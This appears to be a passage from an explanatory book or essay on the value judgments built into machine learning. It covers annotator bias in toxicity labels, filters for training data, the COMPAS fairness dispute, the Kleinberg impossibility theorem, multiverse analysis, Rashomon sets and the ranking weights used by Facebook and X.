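| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | +0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | +0.25 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that two measures have in common. Racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation in annotators' ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of African American English. So the study is strong evidence that annotators' beliefs are related to which racist posts they fail to flag, but weak evidence that those beliefs lead them to rate a harmless dialect as toxic.

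The second study more closely resembled how companies and researchers build real datasets. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist (regression coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21). Some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, which may explain part of the difference from the first study.

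In the first study, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white annotators did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The two groups' ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly. Recruiting annotators by race alone would therefore do little to balance the beliefs behind the labels.

Sap and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

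### What a majority vote does to a minority reading

Builders of toxicity datasets usually collect several ratings per post and combine them into one label. Suppose one annotator in five would call a post an insult, and the builder picks annotators at random and records the majority's answer. The post has a 20% chance of being labelled an insult with one annotator, about 10% with three, about 6% with five, and about 0.4% with fifteen.

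Paying for more ratings therefore makes the builder more certain of the majority's view and almost eliminates the minority's. If the one in five are the people the post insults, and the builder wants to know whether it insults them, the label has a statistical bias that more annotators cannot remove. The dataset also no longer shows the disagreement, so a post that a fifth of annotators found insulting looks the same as one that nobody minded.

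Majority voting can cancel out careless clicks, so it suits questions where most disagreement is error, such as whether a picture shows a Burmese cat. Even then, workers can agree because they made the same mistake. Some of the workers who agreed on ImageNet's "ancient" pictures had not read the definition.

For toxicity labelling, Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers model the distribution of ratings or the individual annotators, and report the annotators' attitudes along with the data. This preserves minority judgments, but a website still has to remove a post or leave it up. Someone must decide how many objections justify removal and whether some people's objections should count for more.

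### Whose writing passes for good

Collections of web text are too large for people to check, so their makers use software to choose what to keep. For its language model GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of web text. It then used the classifier's score as a measure of quality.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score, a probability of being "high quality", with data on the school and its area. With the other factors held constant:

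- an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than an entirely urban one;
- a doubling of local house prices added 1 point;
- an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree also added 1 point.

These effects are modest, and all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, while using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the difference between schools may therefore come from what their pupils write about. The schools were also not a random sample, and the study measured scores, not what OpenAI discarded.

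The scores also had little to do with other ideas of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. In English-language exams, the essay question predicted an essay's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

### Which pictures a caption filter keeps

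Filters for pictures often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that can score how well a caption matches an image. The makers of DataComp, a research benchmark, collected 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from the web and used CLIP to select the best-matching 30%. (The makers of the LAION collections used a similar method.)

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs. The data do not record who is in the pictures, so the researchers inferred it from words in the captions and from software that analyses faces. They report the share of pairs that passed the filter, but the table gives the share that failed.

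| Pairs | Excluded |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 70% |
| Caption in English | 52% |
| Caption containing "woman" or "women" | 39% |
| One face, grouped as male | 72% |
| One face, grouped as female | 75% |
| One face, grouped as Black and male | 65% |
| One face, grouped as Black and female | 71% |
| From websites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist | 75% |
| From those websites, with a sexually explicit caption | 95% |

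The filter excluded captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words. English captions made up 36% of the pool before filtering and, judging by their lower exclusion rate, about 57% afterwards. According to Amazon's face software, there were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups that already have fewer pictures lose a larger share of them. Their figures for race do not fit the pattern. About two-thirds of the faces were in the white group, yet the filter excluded white faces more often than Latino or Black ones, and Asian faces most often.

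The cause is uncertain too. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, so even an unbiased filter would keep more of their pictures. The result for English is easier to explain because CLIP learned from English captions. Running the same filter over a thousand times as many similar pairs would not change the proportions.

DataComp judged filters by how well models trained on the filtered data did on a set of tests. One test was accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, of which the only ones for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A filter can therefore do well on that test while discarding most of the variety among people.

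### Choosing a filter openly

There is still a good case for filtering. Much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech. Image captions are often useless too. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no text description and 10.9% of the descriptions were words like "blank". They also cite research in which filtering noisy data with CLIP made later models more robust. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable, because nobody can take a random sample of everything people write. But they also report that harder filtering is not always better, citing a study by Gao in which aggressive use of the GPT-3 filter made the resulting model perform worse.

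Curators who choose a filter only by the finished model's test score never have to say how much acceptable material they would give up to remove abuse, or whose. They could instead have people label a sample of the raw data as acceptable or unacceptable, then measure how much of the unacceptable material each filter removes and how much of each group's acceptable material it discards. To make the trade-off explicit, they could set a limit on the share of any group's acceptable material that a filter may discard, and choose the filter that removes the most unacceptable material within that limit.

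Suppose one filter removes 95% of abuse but also discards 10% of acceptable writing from cities and 30% from rural areas. A second removes 85% of abuse and discards 12% of acceptable writing from cities and 14% from rural areas. If the curators allow no more than 15% of either group's acceptable writing to be discarded, they must choose the second filter and say openly that they will tolerate more abuse to keep rural writing. If they allow up to 30%, they would choose the first because it removes more abuse.

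Gururangan and colleagues ask less of curators, who would document their criteria and reasons and run a standard set of tests on each filter. Both approaches depend on someone's judgement of what counts as abuse. The DataComp team, for instance, had already removed some material with toxicity classifiers before applying CLIP, and earlier research had found that hate-speech detectors were more likely to flag text by African Americans. Curators who adopted the rule would therefore also need to report who labelled the sample and how often the labellers disagreed.

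## Weighing errors and choosing a definition of fairness

Curators who cap the share of rural writing that a filter may discard are deciding how serious one kind of mistake is. The bank also has to weigh its errors before it can use its classifier, because the threshold for refusing a loan depends on how serious each kind is.

Suppose an applicant has a probability *q* of defaulting. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs c_FP (a false positive), and lending to someone who defaults costs c_FN (a false negative). If the bank refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × c_FP. If it lends, the expected cost is *q* × c_FN. Refusing is cheaper when

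(1 − *q*) × c_FP < *q* × c_FN,

which rearranges to

*q* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights given to misses and false alarms. If the weights are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and in the reverse case it is 0.8.

The formula can also be used to infer the cost ratio from a threshold. A bank that refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10% is acting as if a default were nine times as costly as a lost good borrower, even if nobody there has stated that ratio. At a threshold of 20%, the ratio falls to four. When capacity sets the threshold, as in a care programme with places for only 3% of patients, the implied ratio changes whenever the budget does.

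Collecting more loan records can improve the estimate of *q*, but it cannot settle the ratio.

### From belt buckles to heart scans

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a scientific hypothesis involves a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

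Many of Rudner's opponents granted that values influence which problems scientists study, but held that the scientific method itself is free of them. Rudner argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the method. Even the usual 5% significance level reflects a decision about how often one is willing to make a certain kind of mistake.

Philosophers of technology have since applied the argument to software, using heart scans as an example. Blood appears brighter than muscle in a magnetic resonance image, so a program can estimate how much blood a heart holds by counting every pixel above some brightness cut-off as blood. The image is noisy and the border is blurred, so there is no correct cut-off, but a higher one gives a smaller volume, which can change the diagnosis of a borderline patient. A doctor treating one patient may prefer a false alarm to a missed disease, while a researcher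 compiling statistics may prefer the opposite. Engineers typically pick a cut-off that seems reasonable. Other companies may build the same component into their own products without learning which error its cut-off makes more likely.

The same philosophers propose a test: an algorithm contains a value judgement if two designers who disagreed only about values would have reason to build it differently. A routine that sorts names alphabetically passes as value-free, because there is only one right answer. (The Toronto school boards' decision to assign classes with such a routine is another matter.)

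### Reporting the probability and letting others decide

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this but concluded that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He argued that they should instead report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

In Jeffrey's example, tests make it 99% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet might reasonably give it to pet monkeys even though a doctor would refuse to give it to children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch is bound to get it wrong for one of them, but both can use the 99% figure.

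Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report that the probability is 99%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, which requires another judgement about how sure is sure enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. He also conceded that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities.

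Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, defend a similar division of labour for software. They would judge a risk score separately from the decisions people make with it, because its builder may not know what threshold users will choose, and users may change it later. A score also shows users how uncertain the outcome is, which a yes or no does not. They want the score to be calibrated in every group, meaning that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. They also want it to be similarly good in every group at distinguishing people who have the outcome from those who don't. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave everyone their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between people in the same group.

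Jeffrey's advice is good for the bank, because a supplier that sells probabilities instead of a classifier with a fixed threshold lets each lender choose its own trade-off. But somebody still has to choose a threshold, and a system that deletes abusive comments within seconds has no doctor or vet to do it case by case.

Many risk tools also report their results in a form less neutral than a probability. COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The label "medium" that a judge reads therefore depends on two thresholds as well as the estimate. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must communicate their results.

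A more serious problem is that there may be no single probability to report. The estimate depends on the target variable, the features and the data, so two competent builders can give the same applicant quite different figures. Even a well-calibrated score can be disputed as unfair, as Northpointe's was.

### The figures behind the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 with later court and jail records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, though an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. They treated medium and high scores as a flag, because Northpointe's own guide said that both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. Their counts give these figures:

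| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low-risk.

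Northpointe's defence rests on figures like those in the last row. Flags were right about equally often for both groups, and if anything slightly more often for Black defendants. Northpointe's earlier validation study had also found similar concordance, which is how often the tool gives the higher score to the person who reoffends in a pair where only one does. It was 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's estimates were lower but even closer together, at 62.5% and 62.3%.

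ProPublica replied that the tool might well look unbiased to its customers, who are mainly judges, but not to defendants whom it had wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. Both questions are reasonable, and their answers come from different rows of the table.

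The size of the gap also depended on the threshold. When the reporters counted only high scores as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. They also found that among defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal records and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

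*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many reoffenders, which made the overall reoffending rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The base rates in the table are therefore too high, and the last row is also affected. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main accusation still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

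The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. A few lines of arithmetic relate it to the two error rates.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the outcome is *pN*, and the classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes

true positives = (1 − FNR) × *p* × *N*.

For every PPV people flagged correctly, 1 − PPV are flagged wrongly, so

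false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people without the outcome:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a classifier has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both of two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 have the outcome, and the classifier correctly flags 300 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 0.40. Out of 1,000 people in the second group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 with the outcome and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 without it, a false positive rate of 0.17.

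Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 would equalise the groups' rates. But if the first group's PPV stayed at 0.6, the classifier would miss 74% of the people in that group who have the outcome, instead of 40%.

The formula reproduces ProPublica's figures. For Black defendants the three factors are 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate in both groups, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

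So ProPublica's finding does not by itself prove that Northpointe's designers were careless. They may still be at fault, because the arithmetic doesn't determine which measure a court ought to equalise. The base rates are also rates of arrest, so part of the difference between the groups may be label bias.

### What Kleinberg and colleagues proved

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

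- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share *v* of the people who receive a score of *v* have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible.

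The reasoning is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of those who don't. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group average out to its base rate, so

*p*·*x* + (1 − *p*)·*y* = *p*, or equivalently *p*·(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)·*y*.

If *x* is less than 1, this equation has only one solution for *p*, so both groups must have the same base rate. If *x* is 1, then *y* is 0 (leaving aside a group in which everyone has the outcome), so everyone who will have the outcome gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

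Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so accepting near-equality does not help much. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

Collecting more records would not remove the conflict, because the proof already assumes that the builder knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features, as if from unlimited records. Better features might bring prediction closer to perfect, but reoffending is so hard to predict that it would be optimistic to count on that.

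A calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, although people sometimes take the theorem to rule this out. Petersen and colleagues point out that the two criteria are incompatible only if one applies both to the same thing, either the scores or the decisions. An invented example confirms this. Two groups have 100 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 50 | 20 |
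| Higher score | 80%, given to 50 people | 50%, given to 32 people |
| – of whom have the outcome | 40 | 16 |
| Lower score | 20%, given to 50 people | 6%, given to 68 people |
| – of whom have the outcome | 10 | 4 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, apart from rounding. If a court flags everyone above 40%, the false positive rate is 20% in each group (10 of 50 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B). The false negative rate is also 20% in each group (10 of 50 and 4 of 20). But flagged people have an 80% risk in group A and only a 50% risk in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently according to their group.

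In general, a single threshold will not equalise error rates across groups, so the builder would need a different one for each group. By the threshold formula, that means weighting errors differently. With a threshold of 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in another, the builder treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad in the first group, but a false alarm as one and a half times as bad as a miss in the second. Some people think this is fair compensation for a higher rate of false alarms, while others think that two people with the same risk should get the same decision. A city that uses a model to check welfare applications, as Amsterdam tried to, also has to choose between these views.

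### Training for the average

Builders also weigh errors before a classifier produces any score. They usually train it to minimise its average error over the training data, which gives a large group more weight than a small one.

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) treats how to weigh errors as a choice in its own right and describes an experiment with artificial data. A model that minimised the average error was correct for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. A model that minimised the error of whichever group fared worst was correct for 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority.

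If the minority made up a tenth of the people, overall accuracy would be about 93% with the first model and 83% with the second. Anyone who compares only overall accuracy will prefer the first model as long as the minority's share is below about 37%. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change that preference. Whether to accept a 14-point loss for most people in return for a 24-point gain for a few is a value choice, and a builder makes it by running the standard procedure, even if nobody raises the question.

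### 61,440 versions of one system

Many of a builder's decisions seem too technical to involve values. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses a method from psychology, called multiverse analysis, to find out how much such decisions matter. Psychologists had found that researchers analysing the same data could reach very different results depending on small choices in the analysis. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of those choices and compares the results.

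The system in this case predicts whether Americans have public health insurance, from census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. Simson and colleagues listed nine decisions that its builder would face, including:

- whether to leave out race, sex or both as features;
- whether to drop small racial groups from the training data;
- whether to sort ages and incomes into bands;
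- which of four common types of model to use;
- how to divide the data into a part for training and a part for testing;
- whether to use a threshold of 0.5 or to pick out a fixed 10% or 25% of people.

The combinations produced 61,440 models in all. The measure of unfairness was the larger of two gaps between groups, in the false positive rate and in the true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies). It covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.19, so a builder who picked a model for its accuracy would have learned little about its group gaps.

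How the builder divided the data accounted for about 38% of the variation in the measure. The combination of that decision and the choice of threshold accounted for another 31%, and the threshold alone for 8%. Every other decision or combination accounted for less than 1%, including the decision people argue about most, whether to leave out race or sex.

Chance may partly explain why the way the data were divided mattered so much, which is surprising. Simson and colleagues took the largest gap between any two of nine racial categories, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the data. When the test data include only a handful of people from a group, the model can easily be wrong about all or none of them, and the division determines who those people are. Repeating the analysis with five random seeds gave very similar results, but every division would have had the same problem with tiny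 groups. The range from 0 to 1 therefore probably overstates how differently the models would treat large groups. The finding about thresholds is easier to accept as reported.

#### One model, 28 evaluations

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied only how they evaluated them. They either compared each racial category separately or combined everyone who wasn't white into one group, and they either kept small groups in the test or dropped them. They tested on everyone or on a subset, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model.

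For 94.5% of the models, the measured unfairness varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 under the evaluation used in the first study and 0, meaning no measured unfairness, under another. Simson and colleagues call it "fairness hacking" when someone deliberately exploits this variation. A company could present a discriminatory model as fair without changing the model, by choosing whom to test it on and how to group them.

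A multiverse analysis can expose this because it reports every evaluation, not just the flattering one. It can also take fairly little computation. A random 1% of the 61,440 models was enough to identify the most influential decisions almost exactly, but not to rank the minor ones well.

Training settings matter for image classifiers as well. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran tests on seven image datasets. Gaps between groups depended more on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and the size of its steps than on the depth of the model. Most methods for reducing bias did not clearly do better than an ordinary model with well-chosen settings. Choosing those settings already involved a judgement about fairness, though, because Tan and colleagues picked the ordinary model for its performance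 on both groups, not just on average.

### Equally accurate models

The 61,440 models differed in accuracy as well as in their group gaps. Other researchers compare only models that are about equally accurate. They call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as every model of a given kind whose error on the test data is within a tolerance, ε, of the error of a reference model that performs well enough.

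Somebody has to choose ε. At 0.01, the bank would treat a model that is right 87% of the time as no worse than one that is right 88%. A larger ε lets in more models, perhaps including one with a smaller gap between groups, but it also means that models counted as "equally accurate" can differ more in accuracy.

If two models in the set are each wrong about 12% of applicants, they can give different predictions for as many as 24%, because exactly one of them is wrong whenever they differ on whether someone will default. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an applicant rejected by one model may have grounds to question whether the decision was objective if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

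Two models can also make identical predictions but differ in ways that matter for fairness, and counting their errors won't reveal the difference. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a comparison of two such credit-scoring models. Gender influenced the decisions of one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

If many models are equally accurate, a builder can pick the one with the smallest gap between groups, with little or no loss of accuracy. This matters in American law because, when a firm cites business needs to justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group, the plaintiff can respond with an alternative that would serve the firm equally well and do less harm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that such alternatives will often exist, and reports that several federal and state regulators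 had told firms to look for them while developing their systems.

Finding less discriminatory models takes effort. It is generally impossible to list every model with similar accuracy, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), and one picked at random may be much more discriminatory than the best one available. A builder who stops at the first accurate model in effect leaves the size of the gap between groups to chance.

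But a firm could keep training models forever in search of a slightly fairer one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as long as it expects a large enough reduction in the gap. The firm could then show that it had searched enough, but it would first have to decide how large a reduction justifies another round of training, which is a value choice much like the one behind the bank's threshold.

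Fairness requirements that close the gap between groups can also make decisions about individuals more arbitrary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research that found this effect, and other research in which the people affected considered such arbitrariness unfair. More training data should reduce the disagreement between models that is due to variance, but models may also disagree because their builders chose different features or kinds of model.

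Someone who sides with Jeffrey could respond by reporting a range instead of a single probability. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes such ranges, which cover the predictions of every model a scientist might reasonably have chosen. For many applicants, the range may be narrow enough to settle whether the bank should lend. But a range of 15% to 30% includes values on both sides of a 20% threshold, so the bank still has to decide.

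## Choosing what a recommender rewards

The bank's classifier makes one prediction about each applicant, but the software behind a social media feed makes dozens about each post, such as how likely a particular user is to like it, reply to it or block its author. To rank the posts, the builders need a rule for combining these predictions into a single score.

The usual rule is a weighted sum. The builders give each action a weight, w, and multiply it by the predicted probability, P, that the user will take that action:

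score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + …

Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If a reply counts 13 times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23 and B scores 0.04 + 0.39 = 0.43, so B comes first. B overtakes A once a reply counts more than three times as much as a like. Doubling both weights would leave the order unchanged, because the order depends only on the ratio between them.

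The predictions are the same in both cases and could be perfectly accurate. Someone still has to decide whether the feed should favour posts that people like or posts that get people talking, and they cannot work that out from records of past likes and replies. The records also do not show why people reply, so Post B might be a good question or an insult.

### Weights at Facebook and X

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Internal documents disclosed in 2021 by a former employee, Frances Haugen, showed that the company pursued this aim by giving comments, reshares and emoji reactions, including the angry face, much more weight than likes. The Wall Street Journal, citing the documents, reported that political parties in Europe had told Facebook the change was pushing them towards more negative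 posts.

Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry face in stages and stopped counting it in September 2020, according to the Washington Post. The company's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active as before. Facebook had wanted conversation between friends and used comments as a proxy label for it, so furious comments counted too.

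Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published its weights itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this a first for a major social media platform. The formula was not in the code that Twitter released in March 2023. The company kept it separate because staff adjust it often, and they had already changed it once when Narayanan wrote.

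The table shows how the weight of a reply has fallen and what posts A and B would have scored on likes and replies alone. The first column comes from *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and the second from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The third comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X released in August 2026.

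| | 2023, first version | 2023, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Likes per reply | 54 | 27 | 10 |
| Post A's score | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Post B's score | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

B scores higher each time, though by a smaller margin. In the first version, a reply that the tweet's author then answered was worth even more, at 75.

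The August 2026 code gave a report a weight of −234. As JOPR explains, this weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular user will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. If that chance is one in 10,000, the score falls by 0.023, about as much as a 5% chance of a like would add. Many people who saw the weight wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

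The weights also account for how common each action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score. A reply's weight of 5 therefore reflects both how rare replies are and how much X wants them, and an outsider can't separate the two.

X also treats friends and strangers differently. If two users follow each other, a reply by one to the other's original post counts for 20 instead of 5. Posts from accounts that the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. So if post A came from a friend who follows the user back and post B from a stranger, A would score 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 and B would drop to 0.13. A now comes first, although the user's predicted behaviour is the same as before.

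### What people still decide when a model does the predicting

In January 2026 X replaced most of its older ranking system with a large neural network based on Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engineers no longer had to specify which facts about a post might matter, because the network would learn this from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

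This moved fewer decisions out of human hands than it might seem. The network still only predicts actions, and the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm* describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. X's staff choose which actions to predict (about sixty, by JOPR's count) and how much each adds or subtracts. They also decide what happens after the sum:

- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to 25%.
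- One little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place in the feed.
- A setting between 0 and 1, which stood at 0.65, determines how much a high score counts against variety.

Each of these choices favors some people over others. The first limits prolific authors, for instance, and the second gives newcomers a chance that the formula alone might not give them.

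Staff also keep changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Peter Mick compares successive releases and finds that the weight for marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. Relative to likes, the penalty shrank from about 86 likes to 79, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The December code also stops predicted replies from adding to the score of posts labeled as seeming to fish for replies, a category that someone had to define.

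One of the newer weights rewards time spent on a post, even though users may not choose to linger. The 2023 formula apparently did not reward pausing on a tweet, which Narayanan welcomed because such rewards promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". In the August 2026 code, each second that X expects a user to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the post's score, so two expected minutes add about as much as a like that X is certain the user will give.

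Even with published weights, nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs the code it publishes. X did not include the weights in its 2026 code until August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expressed doubt that the January release would bring clarity, partly because the role of the Grok model in ranking was unclear.

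Narayanan thinks that the data matter much more than the code. He says that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. This is close to LeCun's view of the blurred photograph of Obama, and it may well be right about the system's predictions. But the weights applied to those predictions are not in the training data, and changing them reorders the feed without changing any prediction. Stinson lists recommenders among the cases where researchers have traced bias to the algorithm itself.

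### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed to find out how the ranking changes what people see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten tweets that a chronological feed would have shown, which were the newest from the accounts each person followed.

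Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see more like it. The table shows the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
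|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

The chronological feed already reflected participants' choices about whom to follow, so the extra anger must come from the ranking. Participants also don't seem to have wanted that anger, at least in politics, since they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, though they slightly preferred Twitter's selection for tweets as a whole.

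Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Selecting tweets by users' ratings did not produce respect for opponents, so the researchers had to add it as a separate goal. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side.

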